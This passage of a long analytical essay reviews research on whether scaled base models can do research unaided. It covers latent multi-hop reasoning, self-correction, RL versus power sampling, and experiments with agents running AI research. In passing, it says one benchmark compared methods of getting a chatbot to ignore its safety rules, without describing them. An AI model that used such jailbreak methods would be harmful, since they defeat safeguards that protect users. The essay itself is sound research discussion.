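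Mathematics shows a similar division between easy and hard problems. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tested how often models get the right answer with little or none of their written reasoning. On school-level word problems they often did, and larger models did so more often. On problems from AIME, a difficult American contest for high-school students, this ability was largely undetectable. A study by He and colleagues found much the same with four reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the largest solved the most. Writing out their reasoning added another 52 to 60 percentage points at every size.

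### Combining facts without writing

The defender of the AI Scientist thought that nearly all research combines existing ideas. In the simplest case, a model has to combine two facts it learned separately. It may have learned that Alice's supervisor is Bob and that Bob was born in 1970, yet fail to output the year Alice's supervisor was born.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 networks from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. After some practice at answering questions, the networks got 97% of single facts right, but only about 1% of questions that required combining two facts, such as "When was this person's friend born?" Increasing the network from 124 million to 774 million parameters did not change these results.

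The researchers then added combined facts about some of the people to the pretraining text. With the best mixture, the networks correctly answered 76% of new two-fact questions about those people but still only 1% about everyone else. Accuracy on three-fact questions stayed at 1% or 2% for everyone. The networks had learned to combine facts about particular people without learning a general method.

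Experiments with such small models and artificial text can't show what a large base model learns from the web, where related facts often appear together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) tested whether models could combine two facts, using cases in which a model knew both and could not easily guess the answer. Without writing out the steps, the best models succeeded more than 80% of the time when a country linked the facts, as in a question about the capital of someone's birth country, but only about 5% of the time when the link was a year. The difference was much smaller when they wrote out the steps.

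The reason may be that the first fact often fails to reach the part of the network that needs it. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), studies of network internals have found that models often retrieve the linking person or thing correctly but then don't use it in their higher layers. Written reasoning avoids this by putting the link into the text. But a model that rarely connects distant facts in a single pass may also rarely write them side by side.

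### Why one-pass scores are not clean measures of a base model

One-pass tests come closer to measuring the base model than ordinary benchmarks do. Much of what post-training teaches, such as trying several approaches or checking an answer, takes many tokens, so a model that must answer immediately can't use it. Its performance then depends largely on the knowledge and methods in its parameters, most of which it learned in pretraining.

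Post-training still changes those parameters, and can raise or lower one-pass scores. In Hagendorff and Fabi's test, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 58%, while the older Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 65%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer models may be worse at following an odd instruction about languages rather than at reasoning. Nearly all the large models in these studies are post-trained, and Xu and colleagues gave several of them extra training on the task they measured.

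One-pass tests also don't measure how well a base model performs after writing out its own reasoning. That performance matters more for research, and it depends on whether the model detects errors in that reasoning.

### Self-correction before any reinforcement learning

When reasoning models became popular in early 2025, many people thought the models had learned to check their work through RL. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for this habit in models that had not finished pretraining. The researchers took 40 versions of the open model OLMo-2 (7, 13 or 32 billion parameters), saved at different points in training. They gave each version problems in mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, each with a worked solution that contained a deliberate error, followed by the word "Wait,".

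Out of 240 combinations of saved model and task, 231 produced at least one correct answer despite the planted error. One correct answer is a weak test, but accuracy also rose with pretraining compute. The average correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of compute was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Larger Qwen2.5 models also did better, across sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

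The researchers then varied the last words of the prompt to see what "Wait," contributed. On school mathematics, accuracy followed this formula closely:

accuracy = r × a₁ + (1 − r) × a₀

Here r is how often the model explicitly pointed out a mistake, a₁ is its accuracy when told there was one, and a₀ is its accuracy when it was given no hint and didn't mention a mistake. If a model noticed the error half the time, with a₁ at 60% and a₀ at 20%, it would score 40%. More pretraining raised r, and once a model had noticed a planted error, it did about as well as if it had been told about the error.

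Models had much more trouble with their own errors. For this test, Essential AI used only questions that every saved version of a given size had answered wrongly, and fed each model its own faulty reasoning. In 154 of the 240 combinations, the model corrected itself at least once. The correlation between compute and how often models pointed out a mistake averaged about 0.72 over the six tasks. The correlation between compute and how often they reached the correct answer averaged only 0.36, and was 0.09 on general knowledge. Low scores are unsurprising because the questions were chosen to be hard, but models still learned to point out mistakes before they learned to correct them.

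*From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that pretrained models spontaneously reconsidered their reasoning on about 0.6% of the problems in MATH-500. Models trained on the output of RL-trained models did this much more often. Pretraining therefore provides some of the ability to reconsider, but a base model seldom uses it without a cue such as "Wait,".

A model that visibly checks its work more also doesn't necessarily correct more mistakes. *First Try Matters* (2025) trained models on worked solutions with varying amounts of checking. More checking in the training examples mainly improved the model's first answer and did little to help it fix a wrong one. Examples in which the checking caught a mistake were no more useful than examples in which it confirmed a correct answer. A base model that writes "Wait" more often may therefore have learned how careful people write without learning to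 check its work much more carefully.

### Why uncorrected errors matter over long work

In a long project, as in the 100-step proof discussed earlier, small differences in reliability per step compound. At 99% per step, a model completes 100 steps without error only 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. The 99% model can get the same improvement by repairing nine out of ten of its mistakes, because only one step in a thousand would then leave a lasting error.

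Real models can lose reliability much faster than this. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tested five language models on tasks with 5 to 50 steps and found that their chance of success shrank by a roughly constant factor with each step. On the hardest kind of task, drawing conclusions from a chain of relations, each step cut the best model's chance of success to 86.3% of its previous value. At that rate, the chance falls to half after about 4.7 steps.

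A base model's mistakes also tend to lead to more mistakes, because it learned to continue text in keeping with what came before, and in human writing one mistake makes others more likely. In experiments with long mechanical tasks, models made more errors when their earlier errors were still in the prompt, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models trained to reason at length did not show this effect. For a base model working alone for months, as Alice does, this may matter more than how reliable it is when the prompt contains no earlier errors.

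The calculation is too pessimistic about research in one respect, because many mistakes are harmless and a failed experiment often reveals an error that rereading the notes would not. But the model still has to recognise that the result indicates a mistake rather than a discovery.

### Was written reasoning a one-time trick?

The commenter behind the LessWrong footnote accepted that reasoning in writing makes a transformer more powerful but called it a "one-time trick". On this view, a model gains a great deal by going from answering immediately to taking a number of steps proportional to the length of its input, but developers can't repeat that gain. The commenter was unsure whether even more steps would help and expected that adding them would run into limits on how much text a model can read at once.

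Written reasoning can keep adding to what a model can do after the first improvement. In theory, Merrill and Sabharwal's results allow further gains in computation as the number of written steps grows from n to n² and beyond, where n is the length of the input. In practice, OpenAI's reasoning models kept improving from o1-mini to GPT-5 while the prediction error of its base models barely changed, so developers had much more to gain from written reasoning than the first improvement.

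But those later gains required training models to reason at length, which goes beyond scaling alone. The commenter's view is more plausible for a base model. Letting a model write out its reasoning is a one-time change, so further gains have to come from the model getting better at using that writing. Essential AI's results suggest that scale helps with this, especially with noticing errors, but the evidence so far comes from short problems with known answers. It doesn't yet show that a base model can keep a long piece of original work on track.

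## What sampling, scaffolding and reinforcement learning add to a base model

The commenter behind the LessWrong footnote argued that a scaffold can't supply insight that the model lacks. In the commenter's view, making a model check and revise its work mostly removes its worse answers, much like drawing n answers and keeping the best. The commenter admitted that this analogy was rough, but working it out in numbers shows both why the claim is plausible and where it fails.

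### What the best of many samples is worth

Suppose a base model writes research plans for Alice, and their quality follows a normal distribution. On average, the best of 10 plans is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. It would take about 2.4 million samples to have an even chance of getting a plan at least 5 standard deviations above the mean. If a better base model raised the mean by one standard deviation, about 22,000 samples would give the same chance of a plan that good. This is why the commenter thought that only a better base model could close a large gap.

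The conclusion depends on the assumption that the quality of plans follows a bell curve. Research ideas may have a longer upper tail, with a few worth far more than the rest. If the chance of sampling a plan at least x times as good as an ordinary one fell as 1/x², taking a hundred times as many samples would typically make the best plan ten times as good. The commenter offered no measurements of the actual distribution.

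Someone also has to recognise the best plan. If a reviewer's scores correlate with real quality at only 0.5, the plan they pick from 1,000 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations better than the average plan. A perfect reviewer choosing from only ten plans would do almost as well.

For problems with right and wrong answers, researchers use *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k is right is

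1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering a question correctly on each try, it needs about 6,900 samples for an even chance of producing at least one right answer. A researcher working on an open problem can't pick out that answer by comparing the samples with a known solution. Even a checker that accepts only 1% of wrong answers would pass about 100 of them for every right one. A high pass@k therefore shows that a model can produce the answer, but not that anyone could identify it among the samples.

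### What a scaffold can do that sampling can't

Best-of-n sampling starts every attempt from scratch, whereas a scaffold can save progress. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. About one in a million complete attempts will succeed, so the model needs about 730,000 attempts for an even chance of success. A scaffold that tests each step and keeps the correct ones needs about two tries per step, or 40 in total. This method suits Alice's work on single neurons, because she can test each explanation on the network before moving on. But she has no such test for choosing what to study after she has explained the last neuron.

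Tools and experiments also bring in information that sampling can't, such as the 61% that Alice read off her screen.

The defender of the AI Scientist similarly argued in the thread that the scaffold would do much worse without the search engine it uses to compare its ideas with published ones. The commenter agreed that outside material helps, but saw it as another one-time gain. As an extreme example, the commenter imagined putting a full solution to the alignment problem in the prompt and then asking the model for one. This objection is fair for prompts that contain the answer, but weaker for experiments, since each new one can supply information that nobody had before.

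Many small attempts can also make up for poor judgement about which ideas to pursue, as the defender argued, provided that success can be measured well and results come quickly. The commenter's claim is strongest where those conditions fail. When a hypothesis can't be tested until after months of work, a scaffold has little basis for filtering ideas except the model's own judgement.

A 2023 paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring the gain from a tool, prompt or scaffold by how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. This comparison is useful when a larger model would eventually reach the same performance unaided. But if a task requires the result of an experiment that nobody has run, even unlimited training on existing text might not be enough.

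### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

Like a scaffold, RL starts from samples, but it also changes the model's parameters. In a common version called GRPO, the developer takes a problem with a known answer and has the model write several solutions, for example eight. A program scores each solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The developer then subtracts the group's average score from each score and usually divides by their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of every token in solutions with positive adjusted scores and lowers it in those with negative ones.

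If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25. Before the division, each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a useless detour in a right solution is reinforced as much as the decisive step. Over many problems, detours should be reinforced less overall because they also appear in wrong solutions.

If all eight solutions are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each solution has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, only about one group in 1,250 would contain a right answer. RL therefore mainly reinforces things the model already does occasionally, and researchers disagree about whether it can do more than that.

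### Evidence that the base model already had the ability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions of the same models on six sets of mathematics problems. Most of the models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every set when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

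Two invented problems show how this can happen. Before RL, a model solves the first 20% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on one attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the RL-trained model solves only one.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success in mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 such problems in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution used sound reasoning. They found the same crossing pattern in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible, but the starting models in those comparisons had already had some post-training.

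If RL mostly makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with *power sampling*, which favours whole answers to which the base model assigns a high probability. Lowering the temperature favours likely tokens one at a time. Suppose one first step leads to a single answer with a probability of 40%, and another leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each. A low temperature favours the second step, because 60% is more than 40%. Power sampling raises the probability of each answer to the fourth power, which gives 0.0256 for the first step and a total of 0.0048 for the second, so it picks the first 84% of the time.

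Computing these values for every possible answer would take too long. Karan and Du instead had the model write part of an answer, go back to a random point and rewrite everything after it. They then kept or rejected the new version based on the probability the base model assigned to it. The method used no training and no program to check whether answers were correct, but it generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

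On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after RL. Lowering the temperature alone gave 69.0%, about two thirds of the gain from RL. Much of RL's apparent gain on this test was therefore just less random output. On a set of programming problems, power sampling beat the RL-trained model, 57.3% to 53.7%, though its RL training covered only mathematics.

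### A few decisions that the base model would not make

Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026) tested it on 120 AIME contest problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. They then ran the base model alongside its RL-trained version and replaced the base model's token with the RL-trained model's only where their first choices differed, about 4% of tokens.

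| How the answer was produced | Right on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 10.0% |
| Base model, power sampling at likely decision points | 9.8% |
| Base model made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| As above, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two differ | 14.7% |
| RL-trained model's first choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% |
| RL-trained model alone | 19.3% |

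Giving the base model a single opening word recovers 35% of the gain from RL, which supports the view that the base model had unused ability. Replacing one token in 25 recovers about 90%. But the RL-trained model supplies those tokens, and each one affects everything that follows. With them, the base model's answers became nearly twice as long. Inserting words such as "Wait" by rule did not bring the same benefit.

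A base model that can do everything except make a few choices could be described as able to do most of the work, or as lacking the skill that research requires. Over six months, a researcher may write a thousand pages and make ten decisions that determine whether the project succeeds. A model that could write the pages but needed someone else to make the decisions would not be a researcher.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by changing the networks' internal activity. They identified 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step in each trained model, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they learned an adjustment that made the base model produce it. The trained model determined when to apply each adjustment, while the base model wrote the text.

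For models trained only with RL, this recovered about 76% of the difference between the base and trained models. It recovered only 11% for models trained by *distillation*, which means learning from a stronger model's written reasoning. Yue and colleagues also found that distilled models, unlike RL-trained ones, solved more problems than their base models however many attempts were allowed. Both results suggest that distillation can teach new ways of reasoning, while RL mostly teaches a model when to use the ones it already has. But knowing when to use them is a large part of research, and in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment that knowledge did not come from the base model.

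### Evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability

The clearest evidence that RL can go further is *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025). Nobody knows exactly which skills a commercial model's pretraining covered, so the researchers built small networks of 100 million parameters and controlled everything the networks were trained on. They pretrained the networks on invented word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then used RL to train separate copies on problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

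On problems of the lengths used in pretraining, RL improved the first attempt but not pass@128. When the networks instead practised problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, they got better at still longer problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points. Practice on problems with 17 to 20 operations worked less well, because the base model almost never solved one and so had little to learn from.

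The base model also needed some exposure to the subject during pretraining. The researchers set the same kind of arithmetic in a new context, like changing problems about animals in a zoo to problems about teachers in a school. RL transferred the skill, even for the longest problems, when 1% of the pretraining data came from the new context, but not when 0% or 0.1% did.

This explains much of the disagreement. Researchers who test RL on familiar kinds of mathematics should find that it makes existing skills more reliable, and those who train on problems just beyond a model's ability should find that it adds new ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes roughly this view as the current consensus. In principle, a developer could keep moving to harder problems as the model improves, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize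 Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this can take a model beyond what its base model can do. But Zhang, Neubig and Yue's networks were tiny, and every problem could be solved by combining operations the networks had already learned, without inventing a new one.

Longer training seems to matter too. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that ProRL, which continued RL for much longer than usual, reported lasting gains on some hard programming tasks and unfamiliar puzzles but none on others. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that early gains came mostly from learning the required answer format. After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% even when the format didn't count. In a separate test, however, a base model solved all 29 school problems that it had got wrong at first and right after RL,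 within 64 attempts at each.

Some later results are weaker evidence about base models than they seem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its experiment decisive, but the experiment used only 30 problems, and the gain on the first attempt was 2.1 percentage points, which is less than one problem. The starting model may also have already had post-training.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with the models they were trained from, all of which already reasoned at length. Where the starting model often ran out of space before answering, most of the change came from whether the RL model finished in time. Otherwise, the main change was that the RL model was right more often. Problems that only one of the two models could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points. RL also made the models more reliable in physics, although most of them had practised almost nothing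 but mathematics. This is an encouraging sign that training on checkable problems could help with research, but the physics problems also had known answers.

### Reliability can amount to a new ability

RL may have improved a model's reasoning even if the base model has a higher pass@k when both get hundreds of attempts. A LessWrong post on Yue and colleagues' paper, *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity*, points out that an RL-trained model can reason better and still lose this comparison because its attempts resemble one another. Yue and colleagues tried to correct for this by making the RL-trained model's output more random, and the base model still won. The side-by-side experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues gives the objection more support. With 256 attempts, the base model with 4% of its tokens replaced by the RL-trained model's choices solved 67.5% of the AIME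 problems, while the RL-trained model alone solved 61.4%. Those choices evidently did not prevent the combined model from solving a wider range of problems when the base model kept the rest of the text varied.

The post also uses a 20-step task like the one above. If RL raised the model's reliability from 50% to 95% per step, its chance of finishing would rise from about one in a million to 36%. Under the pass@k standard, RL has only made an existing ability more frequent, but for anyone who wants the task done and can't test the steps one by one, the model can now do something it couldn't before.

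The dispute also has no clear answer without a limit on the number of attempts. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so it could in principle write any text, including every correct proof. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of ability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts, given the same number of rounds with its tools. Read literally, this definition would exclude almost everything. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and rely on their base models having succeeded within about a thousand attempts, which is a small number for a contest problem with a known answer but would be a very large one if each attempt were a six-month project.

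### Whether a larger model would show the ability unaided

In an early 2025 discussion on LessWrong, a commenter argued that light training can bring out an ability in a model long before prompting alone can. If a hypothetical GPT-8 base model began to pursue goals competently when merely prompted, that would suggest that GPT-5.5 already had the ability and needed only about a thousand good examples to show it. The commenter cited long written reasoning as a precedent. Prompts such as "let's think step by step" had produced only short chains of thought, and adding "Wait" did not extend them usefully for long. After reinforcement learning had produced models that could reason at length, about a thousand of their solutions were enough to teach another model to do the same.

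The other commenter thought that this gave base models too much credit. They argued that step-by-step prompts had helped almost as soon as people tried them, whereas no prompt had made a base model noticeably better at pursuing goals. If scale taught that skill, it should have started to appear by GPT-4. The failure of prompts is some evidence that base models lack the skill, but it is weaker evidence if prompts also brought out little of the models' ability to reason at length. The weakness of the first commenter's view is that any missing ability can be put down to a prompt or a set of examples that nobody has found yet.

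The thousand examples also came from a stronger reasoning model, so training on them was distillation, which can teach new ways of reasoning. If each were 5,000 tokens long, they would total 5 million tokens, about a six-millionth of MAI-Base-1's training text. That is too little to teach much mathematics, but possibly enough to teach a habit such as returning to an earlier assumption when a calculation fails.

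A fair test would start with base models of several sizes, all trained on the same human text from before reasoning models existed. Each would then get the same small amount of further training, using only its own successful work. Researchers would test every model on unfamiliar tasks, with and without this further training. If the argument is right, a small model will gain the ability from the further training and a larger one will show it without any.

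The test would also need a model whose pretraining text left out the relevant material. If the light training improved that model just as much, it would have taught the ability instead of bringing it out. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiment with the new context is a small version of this control. Its result supports the commenter's view, because RL worked only if pretraining had included at least a little relevant material. But the experiment doesn't test whether a larger network would have succeeded without RL.

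### When the base model has already learned from agents

Such a test is getting harder to run because developers increasingly add a stage called *mid-training* between pretraining and post-training. The model usually still predicts the next token, but on text that is of higher quality or closer to the tasks the model will later perform. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments, splitting a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

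A model labelled "base" may have had a reasoning stage in its training, as did the one described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Its developers found that longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised base models' scores on MATH-500. On harder problems these examples could limit the model's performance, so the developers left them out and measured pass@k over many attempts. A base model's score on such tests therefore depends on the prompt and the number of attempts as well as on its training.

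Developers can add *agent data* in the same way. An agent transcript records a model choosing an action, calling a tool, reading the result and trying something else when an action fails. Suppose a company runs an RL-trained agent on 10,000 programming tasks, keeps the 3,000 successful transcripts and mixes them into the pretraining text of a new model. The new model can pick up some of what RL taught the older one, as it can from other filtered text written by models, even though it never receives a reward.

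If this new model planned a project well from a simple prompt, nobody could tell whether it had learned to plan through scale or was imitating the older agent. One would need to know how much of its training text came from models, how those models were trained, and whether anyone had selected the text for success. Developers who don't deliberately add such transcripts may still collect some from the web, where people post the output of reasoning models and agents.

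### Two meanings of "scaling alone"

"Scaling alone is enough" can mean that a sufficiently large base model would do research if given a suitable prompt and room to write. It can also mean that pretraining would make the model capable of research, and that light training or better sampling would then make that ability reliable. The LessWrong footnote fits the second meaning better. Its author asked whether scale could make a base model "smart" enough, and elsewhere in the thread required only that the model be capable of research insights before a scaffold was used to elicit them. Karnofsky and Soares also assume the second meaning when they discuss ten episodes of RL.

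The second meaning could cover everything unless testers set limits beforehand. For example, the base model might have to produce a good research plan at least once in 1,000 attempts, and the light training might have to contain no plans from the same field as the test plan. Ordinary RL would exceed most reasonable limits on "light". In one set of Yue and colleagues' experiments, a single batch contained 128 problems with eight solutions each, about a hundred times as many episodes as Karnofsky and Soares imagined for all of their RL.

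In mathematics the second meaning has real support, since base models can often already produce the solutions that RL makes reliable. Applying it to research also assumes that a base model produces good plans often enough for training to find them, and that someone can recognise them. A program can check a contest answer in a fraction of a second, but Alice might need six months to find out which of two plans was better. Even a base model that wrote an excellent plan once in a hundred attempts would therefore be hard to train on its own successes.

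## What research demands of a model, and how current systems meet it

Before Alice can choose between two plans, she has to think of them, and afterwards she has to build the experiment and interpret its result. The commenter behind the LessWrong footnote and the defender of the AI Scientist disagreed about which of these steps is hard. Researchers have since tested language models on most of them, usually one at a time.

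### Two pictures of research

The commenter divided good research into *generation* and *synthesis*. Generation covers everything up to the design of the experiment, including the choice of hypothesis. Synthesis means drawing the right lesson from the results. The commenter thinks this lesson should very rarely be just that the starting hypothesis was right or wrong. Suppose Alice thinks a neuron stores dates. She switches it off, and the network gets worse at dates. If it also gets worse at prices and page numbers, it would be a mistake to conclude that her hypothesis was confirmed. The neuron may handle numbers in general, in which case she should run different tests. According to the commenter, both generation and synthesis depend on a researcher's taste, are hard even for very bright people, and hardly ever appear in the finished paper.

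In the defender's view, nearly all research recombines existing ideas, often in ways that look obvious afterwards, and even innovative work tends to recombine ideas from more distant fields. If so, wide reading and many quick attempts could make up for mediocre taste. The defender admitted that this view might partly reflect their own research, which draws heavily on existing literature.

Both would expect models to do well where a program can check every attempt. They disagree about how much research can be checked this way and how good the underlying model must be before attempts are worth making.

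### Ideas, before and after someone tries them

The obvious way to test a model's research ideas is to ask experts to rate them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review them blind alongside ideas from a language-model agent. The reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

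Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested whether such ratings hold once the ideas are carried out. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 experts. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a post-trained Anthropic model. The experts each spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the results from 1 to 10.

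| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' overall scores fell by about two points when the ideas were carried out, while the human ideas' scores fell by 0.6. The larger fall for AI ideas is unlikely to be due to chance. But with only 43 projects, the final difference between the two groups could be chance, so the study doesn't prove that the people had better ideas.

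In most cases, the experts' scores before the experiments correlated only weakly with scores afterwards, and the AI ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to end up less exciting. This makes it harder to rely on people to filter a model's ideas. A model that had learned from papers what a promising idea sounds like might produce this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, though, and a newer model might do better.

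### Predicting which idea will work

A model may be able to tell from a description whether an idea will work, even if experts can't. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The models had to pick the method that had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. At least one method in each test pair was newer than the model's training data. GPT-4.1, which had already been through post-training, got 51.9% right, and reasoning models such as o3 did about as well. The models did no better when a program found and summarised related papers for them. After further training on 6,000 older pairs with known winners, GPT-4.1 got 77% right.

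Wen and colleagues describe the models without this training as no better than random guessing, which may understate the models' ability. Each model answered every question twice, with the order of the two ideas swapped the second time, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong. Guessing randomly each time would score 25%, so 51.9% may reflect some foresight.

The trained system outperformed human experts in a small comparison. On 45 NLP pairs, it got 29 right, while groups of five experts, deciding by vote, got 22. The best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards, would have got 27. The system also reached 63.6% accuracy on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for a study of AI-generated ideas.

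Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 improved only when trained on the bare results. When they trained it on its own reasoning, keeping only reasoning that led to the right answer, it scored 48%. They suspect that its reasoning about these questions was too poor to learn from. GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on the same 6,000 pairs, improved only from 45% to 53.7%. GPT-4.1 must already have had something the examples could build on, although part of its advantage was knowing nearly three more years of AI research. Small models may be enough if they have recent knowledge and suitable training, since *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that compact models trained for the task matched or beat the largest general ones. That study covered only NLP and did not test whether the forecasts lead to better projects.

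*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to what Alice would want from an experienced colleague. The researchers collected records of 2,653 experiments, which had used about 172,000 hours on H100 chips. Each experiment changed something about a reference system, such as the learning rate, training data mix or network design, and measured the gain. Claude Opus 5 had to predict the gains of experiments it had not seen. Its score measured how well its predicted ranking of the experiments matched the real one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

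Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 across five research settings without records of earlier experiments, and 0.77 with records from the same setting in its prompt. Records from other settings also raised its average, from 0.63 to 0.73, on five projects that pretrained small language models. Increasing reasoning effort made much less difference. In one setting, going from the lowest to the highest effort raised the score from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. Wang and colleagues tested 13 models in that setting, and the worst model with records scored higher than the best model without them.

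Claude Opus 5 did more than look up similar cases. Most records of one change, a variant of the Muon optimiser, showed gains, so a simple statistical method also predicted a gain on a system called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted a loss without seeing any records. Its estimate of the size was 0.035, against a measured 0.036.

These results suggest that part of what the commenter calls taste is experience, and that a log of past experiments can supply some of it. That helps the defender's case, because a model can read such a log in seconds. But it also limits what scale can do alone, because laboratories keep most of these logs private and a larger network can't learn from records that aren't in its training text. Ranking changes to a learning rate is also different from deciding what is worth studying. In all of Wang and colleagues' settings,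 people had already chosen the system and the number to improve.

### Building and running the experiments

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a model on whole research projects. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, a post-trained reasoning model, the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have drifted away from what a prediction model can handle. The model had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, additional money for GPUs and full access to the web. It worked in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold that let it delegate tasks to copies of itself.

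The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Kirgis et al. had surveyed eleven colleagues beforehand, and nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

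When the project also has a number to improve, agents can do more than competent engineering. Kirgis and colleagues list several cases. In one, agents searching for faster ways to train a GPT-2-sized network exceeded a human baseline. In another, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, several agents worked in parallel on training a strong model with a weaker model as its supervisor, a small-scale version of people overseeing an AI more capable than themselves. The agents reportedly improved on a limited human comparison. They could score each attempt by the resulting model's performance, so they could try many approaches and keep what worked, as the defender had expected.

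Claims from inside the companies are harder to assess. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's abilities and risks doesn't mention this.

### Judgement over a whole project

Both of the agents' papers failed. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded them as conference submissions, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents went wrong after forming their hypotheses, which the researchers thought were a good start and much like their own first ones.

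The two agents tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when nothing showed up. Because they began with the most ambitious hypothesis, they were left with the weakest. One had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again, although they finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. A reviewer used the "proof by example" label for the work of the agent studying tables, which tried a few signals from inside a prediction model, found nothing and concluded that no such signal was useful.

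This is close to what the commenter meant by synthesis. A null result from a weak experiment can mean either that the hypothesis is false or that the experiment was too small to detect an effect, and telling which takes judgement about the experiment. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents repeatedly abandoned more marketable claims for negative ones.

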